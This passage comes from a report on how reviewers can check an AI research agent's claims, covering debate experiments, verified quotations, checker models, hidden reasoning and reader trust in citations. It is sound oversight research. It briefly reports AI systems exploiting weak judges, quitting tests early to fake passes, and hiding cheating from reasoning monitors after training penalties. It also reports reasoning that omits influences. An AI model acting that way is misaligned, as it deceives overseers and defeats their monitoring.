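A lone adviser helped the judge, so a summary with some quotations is better than nothing. But human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

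Seeing more of the text didn't prevent this. Human advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. An opponent can rebut the other side's arguments and also reveal the passage it would rather leave out. This is encouraging for the manufacturer because it suggests that a reviewer may need only a small part of a confidential memo if someone with the opposite aim helps choose it.

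Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who immediately answers 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with human debaters and −1.24 with a lone human adviser, so judges with an adviser would have scored better on average by immediately answering 50%. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of their low score, and confident wrong answers explain the rest.

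The agent's persuasiveness also matters. Khan and colleagues had models draft several arguments and selected the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. If that holds for research agents, summaries will become less safe to rely on as agents get better at writing them. AI judges did better when they had more rounds with the adviser, so questioning it has some value.

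### An adviser that believes its own answer

A research agent usually argues for the answer it thinks is right, so an experiment whose adviser is wrong half the time makes summaries look worse than they are. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also let the adviser choose its answer in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used AI models in every role and asked nine kinds of question, three of them about an article that the judge couldn't see.

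On those three, the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected some right ones. On the hidden-article questions, they were less accurate overall than judges with a lone adviser.

So trusting a good agent can produce more correct verdicts than reviewing its work. But a reviewer who nearly always agrees adds almost nothing, and the manufacturer may as well save the cost of the review. Under the disclosure rule given earlier, this reviewer's chance of catching an error without the sources, *d*<sub>0</sub>, is close to zero.

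Kenton and colleagues found that every judge they tested, including the weakest, did better when given the article than with either debate or a lone adviser. When the judge already had all the information, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

### The part played by verified quotations

In both studies where the story was hidden from the judge, the judge could rely on quotations that software had matched to the original. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving judges arguments only, quotations only, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, the version most like a prose summary. Prose of any kind helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. The judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to, so an operator should remove quotations that don't match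 the original instead of just labelling them.

Earlier work tried to make summaries of long texts and model answers checkable in parts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarised short passages of a book, then combined the summaries in stages until one remained. A person could check each summary against the short text it came from without reading the whole book. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that gave an exact quotation with each answer. The software restricted its quotations to text that appeared in the documents it had retrieved. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

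Both methods lose much of their value if the operator shows only the final output. If a book is summarized in stages, a reviewer who sees only the last summary can't tell which stage left out a character's death. Research agents also work in stages, and an operator that keeps the intermediate notes lets the reviewer work back from the final output one stage at a time.

A verified quotation can still mislead. Suppose the memo's third paragraph says brackets arrived eleven weeks late, and the fourth says the customer changed the design in April. The agent could quote only the third paragraph, word for word, and give the reviewer the wrong idea of who caused the delay. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that missing background was the main reason previews misled readers, and that adding it back was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. The reviewer should therefore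 see the text around each quotation.

### What newer experiments add

The hidden-story studies used models that are now far out of date. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports giving judges an opponent's case, but less clearly when the judge is an AI model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, and collected 507 human verdicts across their experiments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a lone adviser, a change too small to mean anything.

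In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. The critic helped the judge in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. They also point out that debate's advantage in the hidden-story experiments shrinks once the judge can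 read the story, so part of that advantage came from getting evidence to the judge.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI reviewers different evidence about patches (changes to a program) written by a stronger coding agent. Of 101 defective patches in the main set, 76 left out something the task required. Models given only the patch often missed these omissions, and in one test an eight-billion-parameter model accepted all nine such patches.

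The researchers then organised the evidence by requirement without checking it. The result is similar to an evidence record that the agent wrote and nobody compared with the sources. Finally, they gave reviewers the official test results for each patch. The table shows results for three of the six reviewers on 122 patches.

| Reviewer | Organised evidence: defects caught | Organised evidence: good patches rejected | Test results: defects caught | Test results: good patches rejected |
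|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With organised but unchecked evidence, the reviewers could hardly tell good patches from bad. The official tests define which patches are correct, so the last two columns show what a reviewer can do when given a decisive answer. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with checks a company could generate itself, the review caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of good patches. A confidential passage can settle a narrow claim, such as whether another customer had a late order, but not the 90% figure.

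What reviewers can see may also affect how agents behave, because developers often train models to earn a judge's approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained to satisfy a weaker AI judge quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic during training kept the judge accurate. An agent trained on ratings of its summaries would likewise be rewarded for summaries that please reviewers, whatever the sources contain.

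### Summaries save time

The best practical argument for summaries is that reviewers don't have time for anything else. Checking all 20 claims in the supplier report would take two hours, while reading the summary takes a minute. Giving reviewers everything also doesn't work well. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors when they saw a long list of an agent's steps interspersed with summaries. In Guo and colleagues' study, the full log was not the best form of evidence for any of the six reviewers.

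A summary may be all the manufacturer needs for a low-stakes question. But when a decision could cost $2,000,000, the time saved by reading only a summary is small by comparison, and the manufacturer loses some of that time again if the summary is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a report that a user had challenged took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

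Reviewers can also work faster because they check less. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A summary is most useful to a reviewer as an index, where each sentence points to the passages it is based on and the reviewer saves time by choosing which ones to open.

### Scoring judgments by their outcomes

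A reviewer can test some judgments without seeing any sources. In six months the manufacturer will know whether the supplier missed deliveries, and a long record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust the next one. The reviewer needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so confidential sources stay fully protected.

The log score used by Michael and colleagues works here too, without the penalty for extra rounds. Suppose the chance of missed deliveries is 70% for each of many suppliers. An agent that says 70% averages −0.88. An agent that counts wire reports three times and says 90% averages −1.10, which is worse than the −1 from always saying 50%. Scoring many forecasts can therefore expose an error in weighing sources that a citation check would miss.

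It takes many forecasts, however. Suppose the manufacturer collects 20 forecasts of 90% and raises an alarm if fewer than 16 come true. If the forecasts are sound, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If only 70% of such forecasts really come true, the chance of an alarm is about 76%, so the manufacturer would still miss a badly overconfident agent about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one port strike could delay half the suppliers at once.

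An agent can forecast twenty suppliers at the same time, but the results arrive after the purchasing decision. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the old model's record is weaker evidence of the new model's accuracy. If the manufacturer drops a supplier because of the forecast, it never learns whether its own orders would have been late. The agent's accuracy on suppliers that the manufacturer kept may not represent its accuracy on those it dropped.

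Many judgments have no outcome to score. No later event will show whether "moderate governance risk" was the right rating, or whether an agent summarized a body of research fairly. An agent's average record also doesn't show whether a particular allegation is true, which is what the supplier's owner wants to know. Outcome scoring therefore works best for frequent, short-term forecasts with clear results, and for checking an agent's overall reliability rather than one contested judgment.

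### A second AI with full access

The manufacturer could also have another AI model check the report's accuracy against the memo, the interview and the agent's log, and give the reviewer the result. If that model runs on the manufacturer's own system, no additional person sees the confidential material.

Such checkers can be accurate. Yang and colleagues built one with GPT-6 Astra that compares a coding agent's report with the full record of its work. On 419 reports, it scored 93.06% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had the same records but only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, without detailed instructions on what to look for. Research claims seem harder to check because the evidence is often spread across a document. *DeepFact* (2026) reports 83.4% accuracy for an AI checker of claims in research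 reports, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent used as a checker.

The more serious problem is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were especially similar among models from the same developer. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but close to 20% if they mostly missed the same errors.

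Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *n* = 10 judges and an error correlation of *r* = 0.21, the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different companies.

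Choosing a checker from another developer is sensible but not enough. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which covers 15 models with downloadable weights, found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but didn't remove the blind spot. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes the judges share. The old forecasts with planted errors that the manufacturer uses to test its reviewers would also work as those examples.

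A checker is more useful when it directs the reviewer to evidence than when it returns only "the report is accurate", which is a second summary to take on trust. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trials and uses disagreement between its agents to decide which values a person should inspect. The system was no more accurate than its best single agent, but it directed people to the values most likely to be wrong. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets a similar task for AI monitors, which must find important choices an agent didn't show its user and locate the evidence for them.

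### The least a reviewer needs

These experiments support giving the reviewer much less than the full file, provided that the agent doesn't control the selection. For the supplier forecast, the minimum would be:

- **Verified passages for the claims that matter most.** A program compares each quotation with the stored copy, and the reviewer sees the sentences around it. For the memo, this could be two paragraphs with the customer's name removed.
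- **The evidence against the judgment.** A second model, or a person with access, looks for the passages that most weaken the 90%. One such critique is probably enough. The reviewer has to check it like any other claim, since critics also make mistakes.
- **The right to choose which claims to open.** The operator lists all the report's claims before the reviewer asks anything, and can't remove one from the list because its source is awkward.

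The reviewer should check some claims at random and use the remaining checks to follow up suspicions. Zhang and colleagues show that a statistical guarantee still holds under this approach if the reviewer fixes the share of random checks in advance, though only those checks count towards it. If a report has 20 claims, it may be simpler to check them all.

The reviewer doesn't need the model's raw reasoning for any of this (see "When the model's own reasoning is withheld"), but does need permission to read the passages. If the manufacturer promised the employee that nobody else would see the interview, no reviewer can check the claims that rest on it. The manufacturer can then run the agent again without the interview and give the purchasing manager both forecasts, which shows how much of the 90% depends on the interview. If the difference between the forecasts would identify the employee,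 the manager should get only the forecast made without the interview.

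## When the model's own reasoning is withheld

Companies that build AI models often withhold the models' raw reasoning, which is part of an agent's method, from their customers. A reviewer with permission to open every file in the manufacturer's system may still be unable to read this reasoning, because the manufacturer never received it. An operator therefore can't always choose whether to disclose raw reasoning, but it can choose which model to use, what to keep of the reasoning it receives, and how much to conclude from it.

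### What developers show and why they hide the rest

| Provider or model | Raw reasoning | What a customer's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden | A summary, which may be empty, and encrypted text |
| Anthropic | Hidden | A short summary and encrypted text |
| Google | Hidden | Encrypted text; its research agent adds summaries if the developer turns them on |
| Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3 | Shown | The raw text |

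The entries for OpenAI and the three Chinese models in the last row draw on Conklin and North's *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The encrypted text lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, Schneier (2026) quotes research explaining that providers send this text to the customer instead of storing it, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. So the manufacturer may have the full reasoning behind its forecast on its own disk but be unable to read it. The encrypted text could include passages from the customer memo, so the manufacturer should protect it as carefully as the memo.

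Sometimes a customer gets no readable reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI models on human rights cases with three sets of instructions. The reasoning summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although OpenAI charged for thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning in those calls.

Developers hide raw reasoning mainly because rivals could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept both reasons as legitimate. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, adds the practical reason that raw reasoning can be long and confusing for ordinary users.

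These reasons for withholding are weak when a single reviewer wants to check the supplier forecast. A rival would need the reasoning from many tasks to train a model, and a forecast about late brackets contains no instructions for making a weapon. But a developer with millions of customers can't easily tell the manufacturer's auditor from a rival posing as one, so it tends to apply the same rule to everyone.

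A better argument for secrecy is that it may keep the reasoning informative. If customers could read the reasoning, developers would have a reason to train models to make it look good. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model in training for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating there. This is a reason to withhold raw reasoning from anyone whose reactions feed back into training, but not from an outside auditor whose opinions never reach the training team.

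Operators whose model shows its reasoning have their own grounds for restricting who sees it. While working on the supplier forecast, the model may write out the customer's name, quote the interview and speculate about who else could confirm it. The purchasing manager shouldn't receive that text, even if the finished report hides every name.

### What a reasoning summary changes

A separate, cheaper model often writes the reasoning summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares summaries from Claude models with the hidden reasoning, which was about five times as long. Some of the summaries changed the meaning. One turned a hedged recollection into a definite value. Another presented a check of an answer as an independent derivation, and a third described only the answer's formatting and left out all the mathematics. The researchers went looking for such errors,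 so these examples don't show how common they are.

Suppose that in the supplier forecast the model wrote "the delay was eleven weeks, I think, unless that was the other order", but the summary contained only "the delay was eleven weeks". A reviewer who read the summary would have no reason to check the memo. If the summary presented a rereading of the memo as a separate derivation, the reviewer might also count the same evidence twice.

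The manufacturer's evidence record should therefore label each piece of reasoning as raw text, a provider's summary or an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. Conklin and North recommend stating plainly when reasoning is unavailable, and warn against generating a substitute that looks like the real thing. An operator may be tempted to create such a substitute by asking the agent afterwards how it reached 90%. The answer may be useful, but it is a new explanation, not a record of the original reasoning.

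### Four levels of access and four properties

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates several questions that a visible account of a model's reasoning can seem to settle at once. It distinguishes four tiers of access: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. With a typical commercial model, only the developer can examine the computation or read the raw reasoning. The manufacturer gets the summary, and the purchasing manager gets the explanation in the report.

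They also define four properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer read any of the reasoning? | The text is available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Measurements of the model's internal activity, and tests that change it |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact part of the model that causes the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
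| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular checker detect a particular problem? | The checker beats a simple baseline on new cases |

In the first case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning had some connection to the computation. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although the jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, it matched the human verdict only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct".

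Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It accepted one claiming that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. Both human experts rejected this analysis because every function involved stops at the same null character. A second expert with the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material was enough to judge the analyses.

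The other case study used 398 factual questions. When the prompt added that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, DeepSeek-14B chose that answer 112 times. A GPT-5.4 checker correctly sorted all 22 selected cases by whether the model had followed the expert. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so reading the reasoning added nothing. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed, which left open whether the reasoning was faithful.

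A reviewer's success or failure at finding mistakes therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better checkers, but even a better checker wouldn't establish faithfulness. They suggest that a summary may remove hedges and self-corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they didn't test summaries and leave the question to future work.

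A proposed standard would attach a short statement to any claim about a model's reasoning, listing each link the claim depends on as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose the manufacturer wants to tell an auditor that the agent discounted the memo because the customer competes for the supplier's capacity, and the manufacturer's only evidence is a reasoning summary. The manufacturer is assuming that the summary matches the raw reasoning, that the raw reasoning reflects the model's computation, and that the forecast depended on that step. Under the standard, a claim with untested links is at best conditional, and a claim with a link that failed its test must be withdrawn.

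### Whether reasoning helps a reviewer find mistakes

Under the disclosure rule given earlier, revealing raw reasoning is justified only if it raises the chance of catching an error. It clearly does for some kinds of misconduct. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which an AI agent sometimes quit its tests early to fake a pass. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

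A model may state a plan to cheat outright in its reasoning, but a misjudged memo is harder to catch because the reviewer has to find an unstated flaw in an argument that looks sound. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this harder task in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Three models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions. Physicists and AI models identified the first error, if any, in each solution. Eight AI models, including one of the original three, then reviewed the solutions.

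When the reviewers weren't given the right answer, their balanced accuracy was 63.7%. This measure averages the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would score 50%. Giving them the right answer raised it to 79.6%, but nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. The reviewers got no better at spotting faulty arguments that reached the right answer, though there were only 24 of these.

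Yeadon and colleagues then gave reviewers the wrong answers that some solutions had reached and labeled those answers correct. Reviewers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When a model had solved a question correctly but the researchers labeled a wrong answer correct, reviewers flagged the sound solution 58 points more often. In most of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. They were largely comparing the solution's answer with the one they had been given, then finding a step to blame for the mismatch.

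When the reviewer reads the forecast, nobody knows whether the supplier will miss deliveries, so the 63.7% figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer can do with reasoning alone. The models wrote those solutions to be read, and hidden reasoning may be harder to follow. The manufacturer should also avoid telling an AI reviewer that management already considers the supplier unreliable, because the reviewer may judge the argument by whether it agrees with management.

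There is less evidence comparing raw reasoning with summaries. Algaba and colleagues (2026), as described by Yeadon and colleagues, measured how much each helped a reader predict whether a model's answer was right. The benefit varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether the reader could see the original prompt, so a summary may be enough for only some reviewers. Yeadon and colleagues caution that a reader can do well on this kind of test partly by guessing which questions are hard.

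*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compares how well full reasoning and short extracts help models answer questions that need facts from several documents. The extracts scored within 1.5 percentage points of the full reasoning on one set of questions and 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on another. The last line of the reasoning alone scored within 2 points of the full text. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from stating the needed facts or the answer. But the extracts were built from sentences already known to contain the right evidence, which an ordinary summariser could not do, and answering a question is different from reviewing someone else's answer.

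*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), which compares the reasoning of several leading models, also found that the reader's strength matters. Strong models could use another model's compact reasoning almost without loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer already stated in it. This complicates scalable oversight, where the reviewer is usually weaker than the agent.

None of these experiments gave human experts a research report with the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, or neither. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared all three conditions, but its participants were lay people solving logic problems. The section "How readers respond when sources are shown or missing" covers lay readers.

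The manufacturer could run the missing comparison itself by planting errors in its old forecasts and using a model that shows its raw reasoning. Reviewers would get the evidence alone, with a summary of the reasoning, or with the raw reasoning. If the raw reasoning raised the share of errors found from 40% to 60%, the manufacturer would need about 100 planted errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still show whether reading the reasoning takes so long that reviewers stop opening the sources.

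### The case for giving outsiders raw access

Davies and Bearman argue that developers should let qualified outsiders read models' raw reasoning and should regularly publish measurements of how useful that reasoning is for oversight. They scored 21 possible measurements and settled on five indicators. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. On each indicator, all three developers received the same mark.

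| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Current disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the computation | Partial |
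| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes monitoring | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

They conclude that publishing all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each of them. But in their table, no developer fully discloses four of the five. A partial mark can mean that a developer tested only one subject or gave summaries instead of the raw text. The developers also use different tests, so a customer can't use the published scores to choose between models.

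Outside access to the raw reasoning comes first because nobody can verify the other results without it. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as evaluators working inside the developer, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access when a particular safety question justifies it.

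This compromise addresses the fear of copying fairly well, since a few bound evaluators are much less likely to leak reasoning than millions of customers. It wouldn't directly help the manufacturer's reviewer, because a company auditing one supplier forecast is unlikely to qualify as an evaluator. The reviewer would learn how faithful the model's reasoning generally is, but would still have only a summary of the reasoning behind the 90%. A manufacturer that needs to inspect its own cases can use a model that shows raw reasoning, if that model also forecasts and cites sources well enough.

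Access to a model's reasoning may also be becoming less useful. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's September 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative.

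*Capable yet Parsimonious* describes Astra similarly from the outside. Of the models compared, Astra wrote the shortest reasoning, working out elementary steps internally and writing down only the higher-level ones. In the supplier forecast, an unwritten step might be the decision to treat three articles as three separate reports, and disclosing the full text of the reasoning couldn't reveal it.

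OpenAI's disclosure drew considerable criticism, but the company released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that publicity alone may not keep reasoning readable. The disclosure did at least warn customers. An operator whose policy relies on reading the model's reasoning should check the developer's latest report each time the model changes.

Outsiders could examine more than a model's written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that the structure of the task and access to a model's internals matter more for monitoring than whether the model writes out its reasoning. This finding helps developers and outsiders with deep access, but not ordinary customers.

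### Why full reasoning doesn't identify the sources behind a judgment

A model's raw reasoning doesn't reliably show which sources influenced its judgment, because a model can use a source without mentioning it or mention one it didn't use. If the developer gave the manufacturer all of the raw reasoning, the reviewer would find the memo mentioned several times and the interview once, but the interview could still have mattered more.

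Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) concerns the first possibility. Researchers added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time on average, according to Naru News. The model is now old, and a hint planted by researchers differs from a document an agent finds itself.

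At a rate like that, a source's absence from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the interview influenced the forecast, and that influential sources appear in the model's reasoning one time in four while other sources never do. If the interview doesn't appear, the chance that it had an influence falls only to 43% (0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5)).

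A mention can mislead too, because a model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied nine open models. At each step, the study estimated from the model's internal activity whether the model had settled on the right answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches detected, the internal signal had already stabilised while the model was still producing text that looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged.

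The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the match ranged from 4% to 92% of steps, depending on the task. The method also tracks only one signal, so the later text may contribute in ways it doesn't detect. Even so, a sentence such as "the customer memo confirms this" could appear after the memo had stopped mattering.

A reviewer also can't reliably tell which reasoning steps mattered by reading them closely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step changed a model's expected score and found that the wording only partly revealed this. Quoting a source doesn't solve the problem either. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) points out that a language model produces its answer and its citation together, and nothing in the mechanism makes the answer follow from the quotation. Across four models, 49% to 73% of the answers backed by word-for-word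 quotations were right.

Raw reasoning is still a good place to look for leads. A reviewer might find that the model wrote that the three articles came from one wire report and then counted them separately, or that it had a doubt about the memo that it left out of its report. A sentence that points to a problem deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because the model could have written "I considered the filings carefully" whether or not the filings had any effect.

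To find out how a source affected the forecast, the reviewer has to remove that source and run the agent again, as described in "Testing whether the agent weighs its sources fairly". This works even if the developer hides all the reasoning. But each run must start afresh. If the software sends encrypted reasoning from an earlier run back to the model, the model may still have information from the removed source.

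Suppose the model wrote that it had set the employee interview aside as hearsay, but removing the interview lowers the forecast from 90% to 84% over enough runs to rule out chance. The reviewer should rely on the runs rather than the model's explanation. The drop implies that the interview had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

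## How readers respond when sources are shown or missing

The purchasing manager reads a report, perhaps opens a link or two, and decides whether to place orders elsewhere, but won't rerun the agent with sources removed. Showing sources helps this manager only if it makes them doubt a wrong forecast more than a right one. If it just makes every forecast more convincing, the manufacturer takes on the drawbacks of disclosure and makes worse decisions.

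Experiments on how readers respond to sources measure different outcomes, including trust, reliance and accuracy. Trust is what a reader believes about an answer or the system that produced it, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is whether the reader follows the answer, and accuracy is whether the reader reaches the correct conclusion. These outcomes can change independently, since a reader may rate a system as less trustworthy and still follow its advice.

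### What a citation does before anyone opens it

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that matched the answer, while others saw citations to pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

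Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from the first citation was about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the other four made no measurable difference. The researchers found the cited pages by searching the web for the chatbot's finished answer, so the chatbot had not used any of them.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with matching ones. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the difference from no citations is only 0.13 points. Their analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Nobody scored the chatbot's answers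 for accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra trust misled anyone.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also found that wrong links raised trust. The U.S. experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data.

People show a similar weakness when they choose between competing answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

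Readers of scientific answers seem to judge citations more strictly. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people judging answers to research questions favoured fewer but more varied citations and marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But people can vote for an answer they like without noticing its mistakes.

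These effects may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of sources or confidence. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the answer, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. The purchasing manager learns that only after six months, so the first impression is the one that affects the decision.

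### How often readers check

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%) by holding the mouse over a citation to see the page's address. People who checked gave lower trust ratings, perhaps because doubt had made them check. Finding a random citation did not measurably lower their trust in later answers.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT users were the most active, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

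Even the peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally assumed that citations were sound until something made them suspicious. One said that finding a mistake would change their view of the paper.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. Both findings could be true, because "some of the time" can include people who rarely check, and people in experiments have little to lose. The purchasing manager, with $2,000,000 at stake, would probably check more often than someone paid to ask a chatbot trivia questions.

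### Sources compared with explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance and accuracy directly. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI model called Theta, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of these answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with three links. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer but did not necessarily reflect how the model reached it.

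| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

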